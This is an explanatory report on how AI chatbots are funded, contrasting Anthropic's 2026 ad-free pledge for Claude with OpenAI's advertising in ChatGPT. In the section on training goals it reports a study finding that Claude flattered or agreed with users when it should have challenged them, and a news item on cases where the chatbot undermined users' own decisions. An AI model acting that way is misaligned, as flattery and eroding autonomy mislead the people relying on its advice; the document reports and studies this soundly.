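# Anthropic's ad-free pledge for Claude and OpenAI's advertising business in ChatGPT, 2026

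## How do AI chatbots make money, and what happened in 2026?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Two of the best known are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic. Both companies offer free access to their chatbots and spend heavily on the computers that run them. In early 2026 they took opposite positions on whether advertisers should cover part of that cost. Anthropic promised on 4 February to keep ads out of Claude, and five days later OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users.

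### Why a free user costs money

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model writes its reply in tokens, pieces of text that in English average a little less than a word. Specialised chips in a data centre run a long calculation for each token, so a reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred calculations. The model also has to process whatever the user typed or uploaded and, in a long conversation, the earlier turns.

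A static web page is much cheaper to provide than a chatbot's answer. A newspaper writes an article once, and sending the stored copy to one more reader costs almost nothing. A chatbot generates each answer separately, so if a million people ask for a dinner recipe, the data centre does the work roughly a million times. Free users are therefore a running expense that grows with their number and with how much they ask.

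The prices that OpenAI charges software developers give a rough idea of the sums. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), published in July, the company lists a price of $2 per million tokens that its GPT-5.6 Terra model reads and $12 per million that it writes. The smaller Luna model costs a tenth of that. Suppose a user's question and its context come to 1,000 tokens and the reply to 500. At Terra's prices the exchange costs $0.008, a bit less than a cent, and at Luna's less than a tenth of a cent. Nobody would notice such an amount once. But ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on advertising, and at that volume the same arithmetic gives $2 million a day with Luna and $20 million with Terra. (These are list prices, which may be well above what OpenAI itself spends, and the message count includes paying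 users. The order of magnitude is the useful part.)

The cost of a given reply keeps falling. Luna's price dropped by 80% the day before OpenAI published those figures, and the company reported that one of its own models had helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. But heavier use pushes total costs up. OpenAI also reported that people send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and harder tasks can use many times more tokens than a recipe does.

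Free users also take up chips that could be serving paying customers. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, calls computing power the scarcest resource in AI. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), she argues that more of it would have brought the company customers and revenue faster. Her evidence is that OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity both grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. That fits her argument, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that OpenAI bought more chips because it had more revenue.

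Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, gives a rough measure of the burden. Compute and infrastructure costs equalled 48% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That share covers the whole business, so it doesn't show how much was spent on free users.

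### Four ways to pay for it

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, "enterprise offerings" and "usage-based APIs". Anthropic relies on the same sources except advertising.

Subscriptions came first at OpenAI. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee for more messages, better models or extra tools. The cost of serving each subscriber varies, since one may ask two questions a week and another may use the model all day. The heaviest users can cost more than they pay, which is one reason paid plans also have usage limits.

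Under a business contract, an employer buys access for its staff, often paying a fee per person plus charges that rise with use. These contracts can bring in much more per person than a cheap consumer plan. Employees on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan who do not use it for coding bring in an average of just under $75 a month each, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

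Under metered usage, customers pay for the amount of model output or computing they consume, much as a household pays for electricity. This is common among developers, who connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to send requests to another). The Luna and Terra prices above are an example. The seller's income and costs rise together, so heavy users don't cause losses if the price exceeds the cost. Friar writes that this spending grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered", which slightly overstates the link, because developers also pay for the tokens used in failed attempts.

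Descriptions of Anthropic's income can differ because business contracts and metered usage overlap. *Claude is a space to think*, which announced the company's ad-free pledge, lists enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions as its sources of revenue. Rijo's account of the S-1 lists metered usage and subscriptions instead. The first description sorts revenue partly by type of customer and the second by how Anthropic bills, and a large company with a contract may well pay by the token.

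With advertising, a business pays for the chance to show its product to someone using the chatbot, who may pay nothing. Advertising is the only one of the four sources that brings in money directly from serving people who never pay. Subscribers may see ads too, as on ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, which charges a monthly fee.

A company can also run a free service without ads by subsidizing it with money from paying customers or from investors, for as long as they are willing. Anthropic still does this, and OpenAI did until February 2026. PPC Land noted in January that OpenAI was not profitable and had to raise money almost constantly. OpenAI's ads therefore began to replace part of an existing subsidy.

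### What a run rate means

Much of the news about ChatGPT's ads gives revenue as an annualized run rate, which is the revenue from a short period scaled up to a year. A business that takes in $10 million in one month has a run rate of $120 million, although it has earned only $10 million. Sometimes the period is a single day, and that day's revenue is multiplied by 365.

For a fast-growing business, the run rate gives a fairer picture of present size than last year's accounts, but it is easy to mistake for money already earned. At the end of August, OpenAI announced that ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. Even if ads had earned money at that pace from the first day, which they had not, the total by then would have been about $550 million. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a news report from April, says the ad pilot "generated $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under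 two months". Annual recurring revenue is similar to the run rate and is usually applied to subscriptions. Here it means a pace of about $8 million a month, so OpenAI had not collected $100 million.

An annualized run rate can also shift when the chosen period is unusually strong or weak, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) warns. Shops, for example, sell more in late November than in late January, and they advertise accordingly.

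### The two companies and their plans

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in late 2022, and by August 2026 it had more than 1 billion weekly users. Individuals can use a free plan, a cheap subscription called Go, or the more expensive Plus and Pro. Organisations can buy Business, Enterprise or Education plans, and developers pay for metered usage. Only Free and Go can show ads, and people on the free plan can turn them off in exchange for lower usage limits. Go is the newest consumer plan. Willison (2026), a software developer and AI blogger, traced it to a trial in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month. It came to the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month, which PPC Land calculated was about 60% below the usual price of Plus.

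Anthropic is younger and smaller. It was founded in San Francisco in 2021 and had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). It offers a free version of Claude, paid subscriptions, an Enterprise plan for organisations and metered usage for developers. Large customers are very important to it. More than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that some American states offer to companies with a stated social purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people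 its conduct affects.

### The events of 2026

OpenAI had put off advertising several times during 2025. On 2 December of that year it issued an internal "code red", PPC Land reported, which directed staff to improve ChatGPT itself and postponed the work on ads. The delay lasted about six weeks. OpenAI then published its plans in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the decision as a major shift for the company. The main events since then are these:

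- 16 January: OpenAI announces that it will test ads on the Free and Go plans in the United States.
- 4 February: Anthropic publishes its ad-free pledge for Claude.
- 8 February: Anthropic promotes the pledge on American television with commercials for the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season.
- 9 February: OpenAI shows the first ads in ChatGPT, to logged-in adults in the United States.
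- 9 April: Axios reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect about $100 billion a year from ads by 2030.
- 31 August: OpenAI announces that its ads have reached a run rate of $1 billion.
- 26 October: Anthropic files its S-1, which contains no advertising business.
- Early December: Friar puts the run rate of ChatGPT's ads at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on 30 November.

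The evidence for these events varies in quality. OpenAI publicly announced its first ads in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and Anthropic's S-1 is a legal filing, but the April forecast came from a leak. Axios attributed it to one unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's presentations to investors, and OpenAI had not stated the numbers publicly. Later coverage tends to miss this distinction. For instance, The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* describes the leaked figure for 2026 as something OpenAI "said in April". OpenAI also prepared the forecast for investors whose money it wants, and outsiders have not seen the full presentation or all the assumptions behind it.

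Friar gave the December figure at an industry event, but it is weak evidence of what the business usually earns. EconoTimes reported that revenue had been running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season. If the December figure reflects Cyber Monday alone, ChatGPT's ads earned a little over $8 million that day, one of the busiest of the year for advertising.

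## What exactly did Anthropic promise, and why?

Anthropic made its ad-free pledge in a blog post, *Claude is a space to think*. Most of the post is argument, and the commitment takes two sentences. The exact wording matters because Anthropic buys advertising, sells its models to companies that advertise, and wants Claude to help people shop.

### What the pledge rules out and what it allows

In those two sentences Anthropic rules out three things:

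- "sponsored" links beside a user's conversation with Claude
- advertiser influence on Claude's answers
- placement of other companies' products that the user did not ask for

The ban on sponsored links covers ads that are clearly separate from the answer, which is the kind OpenAI says it shows. Advertiser influence would be harder to notice, because the commercial message would be inside what looks like ordinary advice. The wording on product placement still allows Claude to name brands when someone asks for running shoes, and it allows Anthropic to promote its own products. A commenter on *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* (2026), a summary of the post on the technology site Slashdot, complained that Claude already interrupted paying users with offers of a more expensive plan. That is one person's complaint, but such offers would not break the pledge.

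Anthropic also names several commercial activities that may continue:

- agentic commerce, in which Claude handles a purchase or booking for the user from start to finish
- features that help users find, compare and buy products or contact businesses
- connections to other companies' software, such as the design tools Figma and Canva
- Anthropic's own advertising, and its customers' use of Claude in the advertising industry

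Anthropic's pledge concerns what users see inside Claude, so it is consistent with the company advertising its own products and with customers using Claude to sell theirs. Meio & Mensagem's *Orçamento publicitário da Anthropic dispara pré-IPO* (2026), an article in the Brazilian trade press, cites projections that Anthropic will spend more than $1 billion on advertising this year. MediaPost's *Amazon Opens Seller Tools To Anthropic Agent, Supports Ads* (2026) reports that in September Amazon released a plugin that lets merchants on its marketplace run their businesses from Claude, with support for ads.

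Anthropic separates acceptable commerce from advertising by asking who starts the interaction. The AI is working for the user if the user starts it, and at least partly for someone else if an advertiser does. This test is easy to apply in clear cases. A person with sore knees starts the interaction by asking Claude to compare running shoes, while a shoe company starts it by paying for a link beside a chat about knee pain.

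Suggestions from Claude are harder to classify, because the user starts the conversation but Claude introduces the brand. Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* announced connections to more consumer services, such as Booking.com, Instacart and Uber. Claude now suggests a suitable service during a conversation, and the user can install it with a click. Someone who asks for a weekend hike may therefore see trails from the AllTrails app without having had that company in mind. As a safeguard, nobody can pay Anthropic for placement, and Claude ranks competing services by how useful they are. Whether anyone paid is a more informative test for classifying these suggestions than who started the conversation.

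### People tell an assistant more than a search box

Anthropic argues that because a chat is open-ended, people supply background and reveal more than they would in a search query. This openness improves the answers but also makes people easier to influence. It adds that ads would feel out of place next to a personal problem or a long stretch of concentrated work.

As evidence, the post cites an internal analysis in which an "appreciable portion" of Claude conversations concerned sensitive or deeply personal matters, but it gives no figure. Anthropic has published two studies with figures, although neither measures quite the same thing.

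The earlier one is Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). The researchers used Clio, an automated tool that reports patterns across many conversations while keeping individual ones private. They started with 4,459,238 randomly selected conversations from Free and Pro accounts and removed requests to create content, such as stories and blog posts. They then kept only "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges that people began for emotional or psychological reasons, and dropped roleplay with fewer than four messages from the human. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

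The second study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), came out in April, after the pledge. It began with 1 million conversations from March and April, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding those in which they only wanted facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or roughly 6%, qualified. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

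The two shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Neither category is the same as "sensitive", either. The guidance study would exclude a question about an antidepressant's side effects as a request for information, even though it can be very private. It would include a question about whether to accept a job offer, which many people would happily ask in public. "Appreciable portion" is a fair description if the broader category is larger than either figure, which seems likely. Still, Anthropic described its 2.9% as "relatively rare" in 2025, which is a rather different emphasis from the pledge's.

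The share of *people* who ever have such a conversation must be higher than the share of conversations. If every chat had an independent 6% chance of being a request for personal guidance, about 71% of people would make at least one in 20 chats. (The true share is probably lower, because some people ask for guidance often and others never do.)

These studies looked only at Claude, so they don't show whether people disclose more to a chatbot than to a search engine. People type symptoms and debts into search engines too. They plausibly tell a chatbot more, since it can ask follow-up questions and gives better answers when it has the background. But a company could also respond by keeping ads out of sensitive chats only. Its software would have to recognise those chats, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their own automated graders make mistakes. The disclosure argument therefore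 strongly supports keeping ads out of personal conversations, but is somewhat weaker support for keeping them away from a request for a pancake recipe.

### A sales motive can hide inside advice

Anthropic illustrates this argument with a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore whichever causes seemed most useful to discuss, such as stress, habits or the bedroom environment. An assistant that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something.

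Suppose the most likely cause of a user's poor sleep is coffee in the late afternoon. The best advice is then free, and no advertiser pays for it, but a mattress company or a seller of sleep supplements might pay well for a recommendation. The assistant could favour the mattress company without lying, by opening with a detailed section on its mattress and mentioning coffee only briefly in the fourth paragraph. The user can't easily tell whether that order reflects medical judgment or money. A page of search results at least shows several options, and the user can learn which ones are paid.

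Anthropic concedes that the commercial aim and the user's interest will often coincide, as when someone does need a new mattress. But the user can't tell whether they coincide in a given case, and may start to doubt good recommendations along with bad ones.

This argument is convincing against ads that affect the answer. It is much weaker against a labelled ad below an answer the advertiser didn't influence, and OpenAI promises that separation under its principle of answer independence. Anthropic needs a different argument against those ads.

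### Even separate ads reward time spent

That argument is about engagement, meaning how long people use a product and how often they return. Each additional answer gives a company another place to put an ad. At an invented price of $20 per thousand showings, with one ad per answer, a problem solved in one answer would earn 2 cents, and the same problem stretched over five answers would earn 10 cents. The four extra answers would cost about 3 cents to produce at the list prices for OpenAI's Terra model, so the longer exchange would make about 5 cents more profit. Anthropic points out that the most useful exchange may be a short one.

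A company can waste users' time without intending to. It might test two versions of its chatbot, see that people send more messages to one of them, and release that one. Competition limits the effect, since people can leave a chatbot that never gets to the point, but they don't always recognise what is bad for them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report on an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, describes rare cases in which the chatbot undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively. A company that judged its chatbot by ratings or return visits could therefore count some harm as success.

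Claude had no ads when those conversations took place, but Anthropic's metered pricing also rewards heavy use. If a coding agent takes 40 steps on a job that needed 20, the customer may pay about twice as much. Business customers account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an interview in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

These customers see the bill, however, and can object to it. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early investor in the company warned that businesses were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Anthropic also competes on efficiency. Rijo reported that, according to the company's S-1, Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5. Customers may run more tasks when each one costs less, so their total spending can still rise, but in that case they have decided that the extra work is worth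 buying.

Because the subscription fee is fixed, Anthropic gains nothing directly from a longer chat. But it needs subscribers to use Claude enough to renew, and it charges more for plans that allow more usage, so it benefits when a subscriber keeps reaching the limit and has a reason to upgrade. Its Max plan offers "5x or 20x more usage". A lawsuit claims that this pitch misled customers, and a US judge has allowed key claims to go ahead, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026).

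So the engagement argument distinguishes the two business models less clearly than Anthropic suggests. Ads are distinctive because a third party pays, and it wants the user's attention and has no particular reason to care whether the chatbot solved the problem. With metered usage, the payer wants the work done and usually prefers fewer steps.

### Ad incentives tend to expand

Anthropic accepts that some forms of advertising are better than others, but argues that ads rarely keep their original form. Once ads contribute to revenue targets, it says, managers look for more places to show them and more ways to make them effective, and clear boundaries begin to blur. The same argument applies to proposals for a small, carefully labelled ad in a harmless chat.

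The post refers to "the history of ad-supported products" but doesn't name any. Slashdot readers supplied examples, including streaming services that now sell subscriptions with ads. A few familiar cases can't establish a general rule, and companies that kept their ads modest attract less notice. The argument is a prediction about how organisations behave under financial pressure, and ChatGPT's ads since February are one test of it.

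If the prediction is right, a complete ban is useful because users can see whether Claude has any ads. They would find it much harder to judge whether the number of ads, or the data used for them, had gradually passed a reasonable limit. Anthropic's shopping features can raise the same suspicion, though, since any commercial activity that becomes part of a revenue target could expand in this way.

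### Nobody fully understands how training goals affect behavior

Anthropic also argues that adding an advertising goal could have unintended results, because developers don't yet know in detail how the goals they set in training turn into specific behavior.

The April study is a good example that involves no advertiser. The researchers measured sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter people when it should challenge them. They found it in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude's answer, compared with 9% when the user didn't. The researchers think that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic contributes to this. Almost anyone would approve of those goals, but they seem to have made some of the advice worse.

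So an ad-free chatbot can give biased advice for reasons unrelated to money. The example supports Anthropic's caution about adding a sales goal, but only if that goal influences the model. If separate software chooses an ad after the model has written its answer, and nobody trains the model on the ad's results, the risk is more indirect and would come mainly from managers choosing between versions of the chatbot based on ad revenue or the time users spend on it.

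Developers can also correct some of the side effects they find. Anthropic trained its next models on invented relationship problems of the kind that had led Claude to give in, and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Many other things changed between the two versions, so the researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

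### Could shopping bring the sales motive back?

Anthropic wants Claude to make purchases at a user's request. Its test permits this because the user starts the interaction, but the test doesn't cover who pays Anthropic, or for what. Neither the pledge nor the announcement of the consumer connectors mentions commissions, which sellers pay to whoever brought in the sale.

Suppose a user asks Claude to book a hotel and two would suit equally well. One costs $200 and pays a 15% commission, and the other costs $180 and pays 5%. The user saves $20 by taking the cheaper room, but whoever collects the commission earns $30 from the first hotel and $9 from the second. The adviser therefore has a reason to recommend the worse deal, even though the user started the exchange and no ad appeared. Equal commission rates would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a commission still rewards a sale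 over no sale. In the sleep example, a commission would be paid if the user bought the mattress, but not if they gave up coffee.

On the day of the pledge, several Slashdot readers expected hidden payments of this kind, though they had no evidence that Anthropic took any. Anthropic writes that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer, and that the company would "like to preserve that". Commissions that varied with Claude's recommendations would be hard to reconcile with that statement, even if the user started the interaction.

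Anthropic made its largest move into shopping so far on 2 September, when it released free example code for retailers that want to build shopping assistants on Claude. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches two commerce agents while insisting it isn’t moving into commerce* (2026) explains that these assistants run in a shop's own app or website, not in the Claude app. Retail Systems' *Anthropic gives retailers blueprint for AI shopping agents* names Shopify, Priceline and Wix among the businesses developing agents with Claude, and Mastercard and Visa among Anthropic's partners.

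Anthropic's technical guide *Commerce agent* describes a shopping assistant that can search a shop's catalogue, compare products and fill a cart, but can't place an order or move money. The customer confirms the purchase in the shop's app. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* (2026) also reports that checkout stays with retailers and their partners. A companion assistant for shop staff can draft marketing campaigns and suggest price changes, which take effect only after a person approves them.

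Anthropic promotes the code to retailers partly by saying it may increase sales. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* advertises carts up to 35% larger and shoppers 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The evidence for the cart figure is thin. *Anthropic launches AI agent blueprints for retailers ahead of holiday shopping season* (McLymore, 2026) reports that Angela Jiang, the head of product for the Claude platform, attributed an increase of about 30–35% to a single partner. Larger carts may mean that people found what they needed, or that the assistant persuaded them to buy more.

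In these apps Claude works for the shop. That is less troubling than a hidden motive in general advice, because a person who opens a mattress shop's app expects it to recommend mattresses. But it means the pledge protects people using Anthropic's own chatbot, not necessarily everyone who talks to its model. Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* promises "no advertising or paid placement of Claude in any agent you build". Read literally, this stops Anthropic from advertising Claude in a retailer's assistant, but doesn't stop the retailer from selling prominent positions to brands.

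### What Anthropic conceded, and what it has said since

In the post, Anthropic acknowledges that advertising helps people discover products and pays for free services such as email. It calls its choice one "with tradeoffs" and accepts that other AI companies might reasonably decide differently. It also allows that transparent ads, or ads that users explicitly choose to see, might avoid some of its objections. Anthropic says it is widening access without ads through discounts for nonprofits, training for teachers in more than 60 countries and investment in smaller models for its free service. It may also consider cheaper subscriptions where there is clear demand.

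Anthropic also promises to explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the approach, so it has not ruled out a change. One Slashdot reader objected that the post never uses the word "never" and describes only what the company wants. That is partly unfair, since the post also says "Claude will remain ad-free."

Anthropic has kept to the same position in later statements. When it introduced the consumer connectors, it wrote that Claude "is ad-free and will stay that way", with no paid placements or sponsored answers. In late November, a month after the S-1, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company still ruled out ads in Claude, while advertisers were growing more interested in reaching its users.

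## Why did OpenAI turn to advertising, and does it widen access?

OpenAI presents ads as a way to give more people capable AI. Less than two years before the company announced them, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described advertising as a last resort.

### From "last resort" to a launch plan

Altman made the remark on 1 May 2024, in a public conversation with the venture capitalist Patrick Chung at Harvard University's Memorial Church. SmarterX gives the fullest wording on its company blog. When the conversation turned to an ad-supported ChatGPT, Altman admitted to a personal dislike of ads and argued that they set a company's incentives against its users'. He found the mixture of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and added: "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us." (Later accounts often misdate the talk. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model*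 (2026) puts it in October 2024, but the event listing in Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University* confirms the May date.)

Anthropic later based its pledge on much the same worry about incentives. But Altman had not promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT. He had ranked them below other ways of making money, and by that December OpenAI was already considering them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* (2024).

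Altman explained the ranking in March 2025 in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech*, published by the technology business newsletter Stratechery. The interviewer argued that ads were the obvious choice for a product with so many users, since most people won't pay for productivity software, whereas advertisers would pay to reach all of them. Altman answered that he was "not opposed" but would rather charge a lot for an automated software engineer than collect dimes from advertising. He also preferred a fee of about 2% on products that people found and bought through ChatGPT, with no payment for placement.

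Over the next few months Altman became more open to ads, and more specific about what he would rule out. On OpenAI's podcast in June, he said that letting payments change the chatbot's answers would be a "trust-destroying moment", according to Barchart, a financial news site. He suggested placing ads outside the conversation, such as in a sidebar or below it. By October, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he was praising Instagram's ads, which had led him to things he was glad to have bought and made him think that "maybe ads don't always suck". He expected that OpenAI could find an ad product that benefited users, but said he didn't yet know what it would be.

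OpenAI was already preparing for an advertising business. Fidji Simo, who had overseen the growth of one as head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined OpenAI in August 2025 to run its consumer and business products. In September she was interviewing candidates to lead a team that would bring ads to ChatGPT, according to unnamed sources cited by Heath (2025) in *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief*. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* reported that an internal document projected $1 billion of new revenue in 2026 from "free user monetization". OpenAI had therefore projected revenue from its free users months before it published its argument about access.

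The "code red" of December 2025 interrupted this work because of competition, and there is no sign that Altman had changed his mind about ads again. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and the Gemini chatbot had reached 650 million monthly users in October. Altman sent the memo on Monday 1 December, a day before the news coverage from which the episode is usually dated, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. PPC Land reported that OpenAI also delayed AI agents for health and shopping.

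### Money or a change of mind?

Altman said publicly that he warmed to ads because he had seen good ones. Critics think OpenAI needed the money. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) connects the reversal to leaked documents that projected a loss of $14 billion in 2026. The Information noted on the day of the announcement that the vast majority of ChatGPT's users didn't pay, and that the news gave OpenAI something positive to tell investors while it was trying to raise up to $100 billion. It had also reported that OpenAI projected $110 billion in total revenue through 2030 from nonsubscribers, presumably including shopping fees.

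Both explanations can be true, but the financial one explains more. Altman's liking for Instagram ads can explain why he stopped objecting, but not why a company would hire an advertising team, set a target and return to the project within weeks of an emergency. The need for money doesn't make the access argument false, because ad revenue can pay for free users whatever OpenAI's motive for raising it. The argument depends on what those users receive.

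### OpenAI's case for ads

OpenAI opened its case for ads in January by arguing that AI is becoming a personal assistant that can help with almost anything, and that who can use it will decide whether it spreads opportunity or deepens existing divides. It said ads would let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay".

Fewer limits let existing users do more. Keeping the service free helps people who would otherwise leave or never start, even if the limits stay the same. In announcing the Go plan that month, OpenAI made the more modest claim that ads would help "keep" ChatGPT available at free and affordable prices.

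OpenAI also wants diverse sources of income. It described its subscription and enterprise businesses as already strong and said ads would play a part alongside them. This common business reasoning has some merit. If subscriptions grow more slowly than expected, a company that also sells ads has less reason to raise prices or tighten free limits. But the company may also come to depend on ads.

Another argument for the ads is that they can help small businesses, which can struggle to be noticed beside famous brands. A new maker of hot sauce may not appear in ChatGPT's ordinary answer about a Mexican dinner, but it can buy an ad below it. OpenAI said at the end of August that small and medium-sized businesses had become "a material share" of its ads business, after a self-service purchasing tool opened in May, but it gave no percentage. It also cited a technology partner for whom more than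 80% of the visits from ChatGPT ads came from new customers. That suggests ads help people discover businesses, but OpenAI chose the example, and the customers may have been new to large brands rather than small ones. Large companies can also bid for the same space, often with more money.

OpenAI also expects its ads to be more useful than most because people tell ChatGPT what they want. Someone planning a trip to Santa Fe might see an ad for a rental cottage and ask the advertiser about it before booking. An ad matched to a stated need probably wastes less of the user's time than a random one. But the details people share also make the ad more persuasive, which Anthropic counts as a reason to keep ads out of these conversations.

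### The five principles

OpenAI published five principles with the January announcement:

- **Mission alignment:** advertising must support OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit all of humanity, and make AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence:** ads do not influence what ChatGPT says, and they are always separate and labelled.
- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
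- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be some way to avoid ads.
- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The principles differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can see whether an ad is labeled or whether a personalization setting exists. Only OpenAI can see which measurements its managers use to choose between two versions of ChatGPT, so users mostly have to trust that it follows the long-term value principle. Mission alignment is even harder to check, because almost any profitable ad could count as supporting a mission that costs money.

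In January, the only ad-free option OpenAI named was a paid plan. Its current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, also lists "a free no-ads option with additional limits", called Ads-Free.

### What people get on each plan

OpenAI changed its limits substantially in August 2026, so comparisons from earlier in the year are out of date. The table uses OpenAI's help pages from October to December, mainly *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, *What is ChatGPT Go?* and *What is ChatGPT Plus?*.

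| Plan | US price per month | Everyday text chats | Models and tools | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Unlimited | GPT-5.6 Luna; limited images, file uploads and data analysis | Possible |
| Free with Ads-Free option | $0 | Fewer messages a day, number unpublished | Some tools unavailable, such as image generation or deep research | None |
| Go | $8 | Unlimited | GPT-5.6 Luna; higher tool limits and longer memory | Possible |
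| Plus | $20 | Higher model limits than Free, though caps may apply | Adds the larger GPT-5.6 Sol; broader tool access | None |

("Unlimited" has an exception for abuse. The help page for Go still says that OpenAI may test ads there "in the future", which conflicts with the company's ads page and its announcements.)

Free users can turn on the Ads-Free option in the settings by choosing "Reduce message limits". They may also lose some tools, such as deep research, which produces longer reports from many sources. If they run out of messages, ChatGPT may offer a choice between upgrading and showing ads again. The loss is probably small for someone who asks an occasional question, but a student who uses ChatGPT to study every evening could reach the cap often. OpenAI doesn't publish the cap, so it is hard to be more exact. Temporary Chats, which don't use or update ChatGPT's memory, also carry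 no ads.

Go subscribers can't use the Ads-Free option. To avoid ads, they must return to the free plan and lose what they paid for, or pay another $12 a month for Plus. Go's advantage over the free plan has also shrunk. In March, Go had ten times the free plan's message limit, according to Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), a guide compiled from OpenAI's help pages. Both plans now offer unlimited everyday text from the same model, so Go's $8 a month mainly buys more images, files and analysis, and a longer memory.

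Claude's free plan has no ads, but Anthropic doesn't publish its exact limits either, as Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) points out. It's therefore unclear from the published terms whether people who refuse ads get more from free Claude or from ChatGPT's Ads-Free option. The offer is clearer for people who accept ads, because OpenAI says they get unlimited text in ChatGPT, which anyone can test.

### Did ads raise the limits?

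The limits didn't rise much at first. According to Zenken, in March, a month after ads began, free users could send only 10 messages every five hours to the main model and one a day to the version that reasons at length. In June OpenAI still limited how much free users could use GPT-5.5 in a five-hour window. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 6 August, then announced unlimited text chats for Free and Go, along with a button that makes the model think longer about a hard question.

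People on the free plan got more messages and, by one measure, more reliable answers. Luna is the smallest model in its family, but OpenAI reported that in an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, Luna's responses contained a factual error about 62% less often than those of GPT-5.5 Instant.

It is less clear that ads were responsible. OpenAI did not mention them in the August announcement. The company had just cut Luna's price to developers by 80%, and a model that is much cheaper to run is reason enough to relax a limit. Competition is another reason to relax one. In March 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads, Altman told Stratechery that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had put a leading model in its free service, had changed his thinking about what OpenAI should give away.

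Comparing countries gives a rough test of whether ads paid for the higher limits. If they had done so directly, OpenAI might have raised limits only where it showed ads. But it announced unlimited chats for Free and Go users without excluding any country, when ads were running in only about nine (more than 40 by the end of August). A free user in a country without ads could therefore chat without limit and without ads, while an American who declined ads had to accept a cap. That makes the cap look less like a technical or financial necessity and more like a way to discourage people from refusing ads. This is a natural way to run an ad business, since few people would choose to see ads if they could refuse them and keep the same limits. But it weakens the inference that ads raised the limit for people who see them, because OpenAI could equally have lowered it for people who declined.

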